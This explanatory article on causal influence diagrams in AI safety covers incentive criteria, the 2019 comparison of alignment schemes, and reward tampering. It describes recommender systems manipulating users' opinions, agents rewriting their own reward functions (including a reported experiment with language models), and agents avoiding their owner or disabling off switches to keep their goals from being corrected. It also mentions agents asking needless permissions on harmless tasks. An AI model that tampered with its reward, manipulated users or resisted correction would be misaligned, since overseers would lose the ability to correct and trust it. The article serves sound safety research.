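# Comparing AI alignment proposals with causal influence diagrams

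## Reading a causal influence diagram of an AI system

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the choices an agent makes, the quantity it tries to maximise, and other relevant variables. Its arrows show which variables affect which others, and what the agent knows when it chooses. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people used them to improve their own decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the decision-maker as a machine learning system with a known objective, and uses the diagram to work out what such a system would do. The notation has barely changed since. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper about getting AI systems to report what they know, uses the same kinds of node.

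Safety researchers draw these diagrams to compare schemes, which are ways of building, training or deploying an AI system. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call them "frameworks" in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. One scheme is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn it reward. Another is reinforcement learning with a reward that comes from a learned model of human preferences. A scheme specifies how the parts of a system fit together and what the system optimises, but not the learning algorithm or the details of the task. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these affect what any particular system does, but leave them out because they can hide patterns that all capable systems of one kind would share.

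The patterns to look for in a causal influence diagram are incentives. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives chess as an example: a player, human or machine, often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. An observer can predict the attempt without knowing how the player thinks, as long as the player is good enough to do what helps it win. The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviour. Suppose a company trains a recommender system to get as many clicks as possible. The system can show people posts they already like, or it can show them posts that change their opinions until their clicks become easier to predict. Nobody at the company asked the system to change opinions. The incentive to do so comes from the system's objective together with what it can affect, and a causal influence diagram shows both.

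### Nodes, arrows and policies

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent acts, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Reward depends on the state. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, introduce the notation with a process that lasts a single step and has four variables:

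- S1, the state at the start, is a chance node, which they draw with rounded edges.
- A1, the agent's action, is a decision node, a square.
- S2, the state after the action, is another chance node.
- R2, the reward, is a utility node, a diamond.

The arrows S1 → S2, A1 → S2 and S2 → R2 are causal, which means that intervening to change the variable at the tail could change the variable at the head. The remaining arrow, S1 → A1, is an information link because it runs into a decision node. It is often drawn as a dotted line, and it means that the agent knows S1 when it chooses A1. Variables with no link into the decision are latent, meaning that the agent does not observe them.

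The missing arrows matter just as much. There is no arrow from A1 to R2, so the action can affect the reward only by changing the state. Arrows also cannot form a cycle, so the agent cannot observe S2 before choosing A1, the action that helps to produce it.

A utility node need not correspond to anything physical. Engineers often freeze a system's parameters after training, and from then on the system receives no reward, but it still acts as though it were collecting the reward it had in training. Everitt and colleagues therefore call the utility a kind of fiction, and keep it because it predicts behaviour. Their approach works to the extent that treating the system as a maximiser of the utility node accurately predicts what it does.

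So far there are no numbers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish the graph, which has only nodes and arrows, from the model, which adds the possible values of each variable and a probability distribution for every variable except the decision. The agent fills that last gap. Its policy is the rule by which it picks a decision from what it observes, possibly with some randomness. Once the policy is in place every variable has a probability, and the expected utility follows. For the one-step process it is

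$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{R2}] = \sum_{s_1,\,a_1,\,s_2} P(s_1)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\;P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\;R(s_2)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward function and the small letters are particular values of S1, A1 and S2. An optimal policy is one that makes this sum as large as possible. With several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their total.

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a building with two rooms. Each night dust collects in one of them, left or right with equal probability. S1 is the dusty room, and the robot can see which it is. A1 is the room it sets off for. One time in ten the battery fails and the robot never leaves its dock. S2 therefore has three values: the robot has cleaned the dusty room, it has gone to the wrong room, or it is stuck. The reward R2 is 1 if it has cleaned the dusty room and 0 otherwise. A policy of driving to the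 dusty room has an expected utility of 0.9, while always driving left has 0.45 because the dust is there only half the time.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. The agent must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must affect utility.

Early definitions were based only on a variable's effect on utility. Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive", which is present whenever the agent would do better if it could set the variable freely. Decision analysts call this value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could bring that about. They therefore added the requirement that the agent's decision change the variable, and called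 the result a control incentive. The word "instrumental" came later, to stress that the control is a means to something else.

Stating the idea exactly takes some care, because a decision usually affects utility by several routes at once and the definition has to isolate one of them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy acts on the world only through the variable X, and the other acts through everything else. Leave the "everything else" copy at what an optimal policy chooses, and switch the copy that acts through X to some alternative decision d. If expected utility changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols:

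$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o, \pi^*\,] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o, \pi^*\,] \;\neq\; 0$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, and $o$ is what the agent observes when it decides. $X_d$ is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if X had that value while the actual decision stayed the same. This is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. Carey and colleagues require that, for every optimal policy, the two terms differ for some observation with positive probability and some alternative d.

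The recommender example illustrates the nesting. The system chooses a post, the post affects the user's opinions, and the post and opinions together determine the clicks. The first term describes a user who sees the post the system actually chose but has the opinions that a different post would have produced. If that user would click more or less often than the real one, the system can change clicks by influencing opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could benefit from choosing posts that stir strong feelings.

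Nobody needs to compute any of this to find out whether the incentive is possible. A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

Each dashed arrow stands for a chain of zero or more arrows that all point forward. X can therefore be the utility node itself, which always qualifies if the decision can reach it.

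In the recommender's diagram, the path runs from posts through the user's influenced opinions to clicks, so the graph allows an incentive to influence those opinions. The user's original opinions are not on any such path, because the posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changed opinions then no longer affect utility, but the system still has reason to pick posts the user would like. This works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the model learned from people who had already read many of the system's posts, the reward would again include the effect of changed opinions. One way to avoid this is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if users saw it alone.

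### Value of information and response incentives

A variable that comes before the decision has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. It has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, the decision changes when the variable is changed from outside.

Response incentives and value of information mostly go together for a variable the agent already observes, but they can differ for variables further upstream. Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and their gender. Race affects which school a student attends, the quality of the school affects the grade, and gender has no effect on the grade. An optimal predictor uses the school, so a change in race would change the school and therefore the prediction, which means there is a response incentive on race. Race has no value of information,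 however, because it would add nothing to what the predictor learns from the school. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the prediction can no longer respond to race, but race gains value of information because a predictor that observed it would use it. Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. A response incentive on race may mean that a grade predictor discriminates, whereas designers would like an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button.

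In the one-step process, S1 can have value of information and a response incentive, because it affects which action is best and the agent can observe it. It cannot have an instrumental control incentive, because no arrow leads from A1 to it. S2 and R2 come after the action, so the agent cannot observe or respond to them in time, and neither can have value of information or a response incentive. Both can have an instrumental control incentive, because they lie on the path A1 → S2 → R2.

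### What a path proves

The cleaning robot does have that incentive on S2. If the dust is on the left, the optimal policy sends the robot left, with an expected reward of 0.9. If S2 is replaced by the value it would have had if the robot had gone right, the expected reward falls to 0, because that value is "wrong room" with probability 0.9 and "stuck" with probability 0.1. The two terms of the formula are therefore 0 and 0.9.

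Now only one function changes. The owner gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot reaches either room, dusty or not, and 0 when it is stuck.

| | Reward for cleaning the dusty room | Reward for reaching either room |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | drive to the dusty room | any |
| Expected reward if the robot sees S1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected reward if it cannot see S1 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Expected reward with S2 as the other room would have made it | 0 | 0.9 |

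The graph is unchanged, and every arrow in it still represents a real effect. The action still affects which room the robot reaches, and the state still affects the reward, because a stuck robot gets none. But the part of S2 that the robot can change no longer affects the reward, so the instrumental control incentive on S2 is gone. The incentives on S1 are gone too. A robot that always drives left and ignores the dust is now optimal.

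If a graph has no path from the decision through X to utility, no choice of functions can produce an instrumental control incentive on X. If there is a path, some choice of functions produces one, and whether the real system has it depends on numbers that the graph leaves out. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the standard terms for this. A graphical criterion is sound if the incentive is absent whenever the criterion rules it out, and complete if it rules the incentive out whenever the graph alone could justify doing so. The path criterion is both. A simple model, which can be built on any such path in any graph, shows why it is complete. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let every later variable on the path copy the one before it. The agent picks 1 and gets a utility of 1, but changing X to the value it would have had under a decision of 0 lowers the utility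 to 0.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between the incentives a graph allows and those that are actually present. In their introductory post, Everitt and colleagues list the incentives that each node of the one-step process "has", including value of control for S1. Their graph allows that incentive, but the robot that sees the dust would gain nothing from deciding where the dust falls, since it earns 0.9 either way.

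A path is still a good reason to suspect an incentive. The altered robot lost its incentive only because the two rooms gave exactly the same reward. If the dusty room gave 1.01 and the other gave 1, the incentive would return, though it would make a difference of only 0.009 to expected reward. Exact ties seem unlikely in a system that nobody designed to have them. The graph cannot distinguish a difference of 0.009 from one of 0.9, and Everitt and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

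The conclusion that an agent has no incentive to influence X holds only if the diagram's arrows are right. Correct probabilities are not enough, because two diagrams can agree on every probability and still differ in their incentives. The conclusion also covers only influence that serves the agent's utility, so the agent may still change X as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### From one decision to many

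Everitt and colleagues proved their criteria for diagrams with a single decision node, which is enough for a system that labels images or picks one advertisement for each visitor. A reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly, so the diagram of its Markov decision process has a column of nodes for each time step, with a decision node for each action (A1, A2 and so on).

The usual remedy is to treat the choice of the whole policy as the single decision. A new decision node, Π, represents the rule the agent will follow throughout. The actions become chance nodes, with arrows from Π and from the states the rule takes as input. The single-decision criterion then applies to paths such as Π → A1 → S2 → R2. Langlois and Everitt, whose work Everitt and colleagues summarise, had another reason to draw their diagrams this way. They were studying agents whose actions a user can override, so the agent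 fully controlled its policy but not its individual actions.

Collapsing the decisions into Π loses some detail. Everitt and colleagues point out that an analyst can no longer tell which action an incentive belongs to. The information link S1 → A1 also becomes an ordinary causal arrow, because the agent now chooses Π before it observes anything. An analyst who wants to know how a single action responds to the state has to return to the diagram with separate decisions. The collapse also requires all the decisions to belong to one agent.

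Where there are several agents, an analyst can instead hold all but one decision fixed and apply the criteria to the remaining one, but the other agents may adapt. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this problem with the actor-critic architecture, a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path in the diagram leads from the actor's choice through the state of the world to that score. By the criterion, then, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict real reward, which depends on the state, so an actor that maximizes its score behaves as if it were trying to control the state. A finding of "no incentive" from the single-decision criterion is reliable only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change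 being considered.

Theorems also exist for diagrams with many decisions, but they are more limited. Carey reports a complete criterion for value of information in diagrams where a single agent may forget things between decisions, but only things that would no longer help it choose. The thesis also adds to what researchers know about agents that forget something useful, but leaves a complete criterion for them as an open problem.

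## How the comparison of alignment schemes by diagram developed

Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, has been central to this work since it began. Before turning to influence diagrams, he used ordinary causal graphs, which have no decision or utility nodes. Everitt and Hutter (2018) used these graphs in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* to classify the ways a reinforcement learning agent can end up with the wrong goal. They considered agents whose reward function a programmer writes in advance, agents that a human rewards, and agents that learn a reward function from people as they go. For each kind of agent, they listed failures and ways to remove the causes.

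They defined misalignment as an expected distance between two utility functions:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot{u} - \tilde{u}|\;\big|\;\mathrm{do}(\pi_1 = \pi)\,\big]$$

Here $\tilde{u}$ is what the agent maximises, and $\dot{u}$ is how well the outcome suits the human, as far as the agent's actions and observations reveal it. $\mu$ is the true environment, and $\mathrm{do}(\pi_1 = \pi)$ means that the agent starts with policy $\pi$. Both utilities are on a common scale, so the choice of units makes no difference. Calculating this number requires knowing what the human wants in every possible history. The later papers instead look for a path from the agent's decision, through something it should leave alone, to its utility, a check that requires only a graph.

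The 2018 graphs already included an arrow from the agent's action to its own future policy. Everitt and Hutter added it because a real agent is part of the world it acts on and may be able to alter its own workings, including its reward function. They later replaced the report with a paper on reward tampering that uses causal influence diagrams.

Everitt and colleagues added the decision and utility nodes in February 2019, in *Understanding Agent Incentives*. They asked what an agent has an incentive to observe before it decides, and what it has an incentive to control. Their running example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to get fit. The system would benefit from knowing how active the user is, but it has only a step count from a fitness tracker. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would add no information. The paper also contains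 the idea behind the later comparison, which is that different training methods can produce different diagrams, so the diagrams can help identify methods with bad incentives.

The February paper dealt only with agents that make a single decision. It announced a second part on several decisions and several agents, but that extension was still listed as work in progress in 2021.

### The comparison of June 2019

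Four months later Everitt and three DeepMind colleagues, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, drew the main alignment schemes of the day in one notation. They wanted to make the schemes easier to compare, and hoped the diagrams would also serve as a visual introduction to the field. Researchers had proposed each scheme using different concepts and assumptions. Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, are both ways for an agent to learn what a human wants, but it was hard to see exactly how they differed.

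"Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams" divides the schemes into those based on Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts on the world over many time steps, and those based on question answering, in which a system receives a question and returns an answer. The paper attributes some safety advantage to question answering, since such systems do not act on the world directly or plan far ahead.

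The paper has thirteen diagrams, three of them for standard reinforcement learning. Some show an alignment scheme and others show the problem that a scheme is meant to solve. The last column below gives only the conclusions about incentives that are stated in the paper.

| Set-up | How it works | Incentive conclusion stated in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-process schemes** | | |
| Standard reinforcement learning | The agent acts to earn reward from a fixed reward function | None |
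| Reinforcement learning with a changeable reward function | The agent's actions can alter how reward is computed | The agent has an incentive to influence the reward function |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The agent judges simulated futures by the present reward function | This solves the problem above |
| Reward modelling | A model trained on human feedback supplies the reward | None |
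| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Human and agent maximise the same reward, which only the human knows | None |
| **Question-answering schemes** | | |
| Supervised learning | The system learns from correct answers that its own answers cannot affect | No incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions |
| Supervised learning with answers that affect the outcome | People act on a prediction before anyone checks it | The system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions |
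| Counterfactual oracle | The system earns reward as if nobody had read its answer | The incentive above disappears |
| Debate | Two systems argue, and the one that convinces the user earns reward | None |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Weaker systems answer simpler questions, and a user combines the answers to train a stronger system | None |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many specialised systems use one another's outputs | None |

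The paper's stated conclusions cover two problems, changing the reward function and making self-fulfilling predictions, and the ways to avoid each. For reward modelling, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, debate, amplification and AI services, the paper explains the diagrams but leaves readers to work out the incentives.

Their comparison of reward modelling with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is typical. They point out that human preferences determine the reward directly in the cooperative scheme, but only through feedback in reward modelling. They don't say whether either agent would gain by manipulating the human. Their reward-modelling diagram contains a path from an early action, through human feedback, to a later reward. Under the path criterion, that allows an incentive to influence the feedback, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

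One likely reason for the gap is that the theory wasn't ready. The criteria published in February covered only a single decision by one agent, but the decision-process diagrams all show several decisions, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, debate and AI services all involve more than one decision-maker. The instrumental control incentive had not yet been defined, so when the authors discussed self-fulfilling predictions, they had to say separately that the system had an incentive to affect the world and that it was able to. They expected later studies with diagrams to find further problems in the schemes.

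### Better theory, software and several agents

Everitt developed some of the missing theory with Ryan Carey, then in Oxford. Carey recalls talking with Everitt in 2019 about how the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models might apply to AI safety. In 2020 the two published a preprint with Eric Langlois and Shane Legg that defined the control incentive. Everitt and colleagues then combined this preprint with the one from February 2019 in *Agent Incentives*, which appeared in 2021 and remains the standard reference for the definitions.

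In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues also used a more detailed kind of model, the structural causal influence model, an idea that the statistician Philip Dawid had proposed in 2002. They needed it because their new definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives depend on counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had chosen differently. The probability distributions in the February 2019 models are enough to predict what happens if somebody changes a variable, but not to work out counterfactuals. In a structural model, each variable is an exact function of its parents and its own random term. Holding the random terms fixed while changing the decision gives the counterfactual.

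Several names changed at the same time, which can confuse anyone who reads the older papers. Everitt and colleagues list the changes in their progress report:

- "Observation incentive" became value of information.
- "Intervention incentive" became value of control.
- "Control incentive" became instrumental control incentive.

The first two changes brought back names that decision analysts had used for decades.

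*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library for building and analysing causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and the library identifies which incentives the graph allows. If the user also supplies probabilities, it can find optimal policies.

Fox and colleagues mention comparing safety schemes as one use for incentive analysis. But the version of the software they describe could check incentives only in diagrams with a single decision. For diagrams with several agents, it could find Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. So it could have solved a small numerical model of debate, but could not have listed the incentives that the debate diagram allows.

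Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had already introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in 2003. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) connected them more closely to standard game theory, which usually represents a game as a tree of moves. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit in their progress report with the example of a shop and a customer. The shop knows its stock level and chooses between full price and half price. The customer sees the price, knows how much they want the product, and decides whether to buy.

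The customer might threaten to buy only at half price. If they really want the product, they will do better by paying full price than by going without, so the shop should ignore the threat. To rule out such threats formally, an analyst needs to solve the customer's decision as a separate, smaller game. The diagram makes this possible because the shop's stock doesn't affect the customer's payoff once the price is fixed. In the game tree, the customer's decision spans several branches because they don't know the stock, so there is no separate smaller game to solve.

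This was progress on predicting what several agents will do, but there was not yet a general theory of the incentives in such diagrams. Everitt and colleagues described their results as preparation for one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) developed the causal analysis further, and *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) added games in which the causal structure is uncertain.

Other research groups had begun to use the diagrams by 2021. One analysed whether an agent designed to be unambitious would try to break out of its confinement. Another used them to explain reward learning that an agent cannot influence, and Koen Holtman used them to design agents that are indifferent to human intervention.

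### From comparing schemes to defining problems

As of late 2026, no later paper seems to have compared as many schemes as the 2019 paper, though some make narrower comparisons. The reward tampering paper compares several remedies for one problem, and Langlois and Everitt compare how four learning algorithms respond when a user overrides their actions. Carey also describes 2022 work in which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues grouped a range of safety proposals under one idea, the path-specific objective. An agent with such an objective gets no credit for effects that run through a delicate part of the world, such as a user's preferences.

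The closest recent example is *MONA* (2025), which compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a scheme that rewards an agent only for the immediate result of each action and for an overseer's approval. Its main theorem about incentives applies the path criterion to both diagrams. According to the theorem, an ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the next state and on the reward and approval for that step. For the ordinary agent, though, the criterion shows only that the graph allows these incentives.

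Carey's 2024 thesis suggests why researchers moved away from cataloguing. He says the diagrams succeeded in organising ideas about safety, but finds that few people had turned them into practical tools. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users, for example, an engineer needs to know either how the system represents that manipulation or how the users' preferences would have developed without it. Leading AI systems did not usually contain an explicit causal model, and data about users can be expensive. The redesigned system might also perform worse.

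He therefore recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. In his own work on shutdown, for example, he and Everitt define a family of diagrams in which a human can tell an AI system to shut down, and prove that the human will come to no harm if the system obeys and acts cautiously and the human is vigilant. Other researchers have used causal models of agents to define deception and manipulation, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does the same for honest reporting.

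In a different line of work, AI agents use the diagrams themselves. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts. The model builds the diagram with functions based on PyCID, and a program checks it for errors such as cycles. The researchers then turn the diagram into text, put it at the start of the prompt and ask the model to consider the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

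They tested the method on RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases in which an agent receives harmful code to run or a request to write some. These are the results for an agent based on GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Refused | Harmful code succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 18% | 70% |
| Benchmark's own safety prompt | 31% | 54% |
| Causal influence diagram | 47% | 42% |

The improvement over safety prompts was smaller on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests. On harmless phone tasks, agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved their goals up to 14% less often with the method than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the method would help a current agent.

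These diagrams also serve a different purpose from those of 2019. In a researcher's diagram of reward modelling, the utility node represents what training actually rewards, and the researcher uses the diagram to predict the system's behaviour. In the language model's diagram, the utility nodes represent goals that users would like the model to pursue, such as helpfulness and safety. The diagram may improve the model's reasoning, but the paths in it are not evidence of the model's own incentives.

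*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, makes a similar distinction. It calls the earlier analysis "descriptive" because that work derives the incentives that a given causal graph implies. The paper instead aims to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether they change what the agent does.

The models have also spread to economics. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) adapt them to computing systems made of many parts. They allow limits on what an agent can choose and leave some inputs open so that one model can connect to another. They can also represent how an agent forms memories, instead of assuming that it makes perfect use of everything it has observed. They discuss AI safety as background, and their intended uses include simulating economic policy and designing information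 systems. Their models contain only one agent, and they leave models with several agents to future work.

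## Reinforcement learning when the reward function can be changed

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent can gain reward only by changing the state, because the reward function is fixed. If the agent doesn't know the reward function, the diagram also includes a latent node Θ, the reward parameter, which determines how much reward each state gives. Arrows run from Θ to every reward, but none run from the agent's actions to Θ.

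This picture can be wrong because some physical system has to compute the reward (Everitt and colleagues, 2019). That system is usually a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that could reach the program might edit it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives some real precedents. In the 1950s, researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats kept pressing the button that stimulated them, forgetting to eat and sleep. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

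### A reward parameter at each time step

To show this possibility, the diagram needs a separate reward parameter for each time step: Θ1, Θ2, Θ3 and so on. The reward at step t now depends on the state and on the reward function in force at that moment:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

Each parameter depends on the previous one, on the state and action just before it, and on Θ*, the reward function the user actually intends. The diagram has an arrow from Θ* because users correct the program as they notice mistakes, and one from the action because the agent may be able to interfere.

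Two kinds of path now lead from the first action to reward:

- A1 → S2 → R2, where the agent earns reward by changing the world.
- A1 → Θ2 → R2, where it earns reward by changing the reward function. The path continues through Θ3 to R3, so one change can pay off for as long as it lasts.

By the path criterion, the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on Θ2. Everitt and colleagues say only that a standard agent "may" have this incentive, and they note that an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by influencing Θ2.

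The arrow from A1 to Θ2 doesn't distinguish tampering from acceptable influence. A robot that drives up to its owner and gets a correction affects Θ2, and so does one that edits the reward function file. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a set of conditions, not shown in the graph, under which the user expects the reward function to end up correct. Typical conditions are that the agent doesn't change the source code and doesn't avoid the user. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

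Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show how strong the incentive can be in an earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine a chess program that sends its moves as text. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives maximum utility whatever happens on the board. They prove that if an agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, sending this command is optimal. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, which makes later utility count for less, sending the command yields 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. In the worst case they describe, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving utility, and may be hard to stop.

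Language models have rewritten their own reward functions in experiments. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then edited their reward function without having been trained to, in fewer than 1% of trials. The review calls the training artificial. Further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour. The study shows that a model can find the path through Θ, but it is weak evidence of how often models would take that path after ordinary training.

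### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation. At each step k the agent does the following:

1. It reads the reward function now in force, Θ_k.
2. For each policy it could follow, it uses a model of the world to simulate the states that would result.
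3. It scores all those states with Θ_k, even the ones far in the future, and adds up the scores.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total.
5. At step k + 1 it reads the reward function again, which may have changed, and repeats the process.

The only difference from the standard objective is a subscript. If the last step is m, the agent at step k stops maximising the expected value of the first sum below and maximises that of the second:

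$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

Θ_k already has its value when the agent chooses its action, so no path leads from the action to Θ_k. Later reward functions can still change, but they no longer determine the agent's score. The chess program has no reason to send its command, because its current reward function rewards winning, and a future version that receives the maximum reward for any move would probably play worse.

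Bill Hibbard proved a version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He assumed that an agent modifies itself only when the change makes it strictly better off by its current utility function, and showed that such an agent leaves that function alone. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues drops this assumption and shows that even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, any new policy it adopts will still be optimal by the original utility function. This is a better safety guarantee because it covers every optimal policy, instead of showing only that a safe one exists.

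The remedy suits agents that plan with a model of the world. A learning algorithm that tries out policies and keeps the one that earned the most reward still uses the first sum, because the rewards it compares come from the reward function in force at the time.

### Two ways to handle changing preferences

An agent that re-reads its reward function at every step may pursue different goals at different times. In the gridworld that Everitt and colleagues use as their running example, an agent might push rocks into a goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency, because the plan that looked best at one step no longer looks best at the next, even though nothing unexpected has happened in the world.

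How the agent responds to this depends on what it assumes about its own later actions when it simulates the future in step 2. It can predict that those actions will serve whatever reward function is in force at the time, or it can assume that they will serve the current one. Everitt and colleagues call agents that make the first, accurate prediction "TI-considering" and the others "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

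A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a cleaning robot works two shifts and its reward function pays only for vacuuming. On the first shift it has three options:

- **Hall:** Vacuum the large hall, which is worth 1 point. The owner is there and will switch the robot to a reward function that pays only for mopping.
- **Study:** Vacuum the small study, which is worth 0.6. The owner will not find the robot, so the reward function stays the same.
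- **Rewrite:** Clean nothing, and change the reward function to pay 10 points per shift for anything at all.

On the second shift the robot can vacuum or mop a bedroom. The job earns 1 point if the reward function rewards it and 0 if not. Any change to the reward function takes effect before the first shift's points are counted. The table shows the total that each kind of agent expects from each option.

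| First shift | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = **2** |
| Study | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 1 = **1.6** | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
| Rewrite | 10 + 10 = **20** | at most 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The standard agent rewrites its reward function. The TI-considering agent doesn't, but it goes to the study to avoid its owner, because with a new reward function that favors mopping it would do no vacuuming on the second shift. The TI-ignoring agent goes to the hall, receives the new reward function and mops on the second shift, as the owner wants. It had wrongly forecast 2 points because it assumed it would still be vacuuming.

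The TI-ignoring agent does not seek out the owner either. If the study were the larger room, the agent would go there, and the owner would have to find it.

The two diagrams differ in the same way. For the TI-considering agent, the second action responds to the second reward function, which opens this path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

Here R3 is the score that the *first* reward function gives to the third state. Because A1 and A2 may serve different reward functions, Everitt and colleagues draw the agent at each step as a separate agent in a multi-agent influence diagram. Because of the path, the agent may gain by influencing Θ2. Under the assumptions discussed below, its only reason to do so is to preserve its current reward function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems in general would protect their goals in this way.

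The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no arrow from Θ2 to A2, because the simulated second action serves Θ1. No path leads from Θ2 to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence Θ2 in either direction.

Researchers' views of which agent is safer have shifted. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues concluded that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function, as a TI-considering agent does. An agent that ignores the consequences might damage its own software by accident. But they also noted that an agent that anticipates them will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. By 2021 Everitt and colleagues no longer recommended one kind over the other. They thought the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. If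 the first reward function is likely to contain mistakes, that favours the TI-ignoring agent.

An engineer may make this choice without realising it, by picking a learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a related case, in which something overrides the agent's actions while its reward function stays the same. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action a in state s from the best action available in the following state s′:

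$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The maximum is over every action the agent could take next, including those an overseer would block, so Q-learning learns as though nobody ever intervened. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses one particular next action instead of the best one. If that is the action taken after any override, the agent takes overrides into account and may have an incentive to seek situations where overrides are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. If it is the action the agent's own policy would have picked, Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, also take overrides into account. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the same division may apply to changes in the reward function, though Langlois and Everitt's proofs don't cover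 that case.

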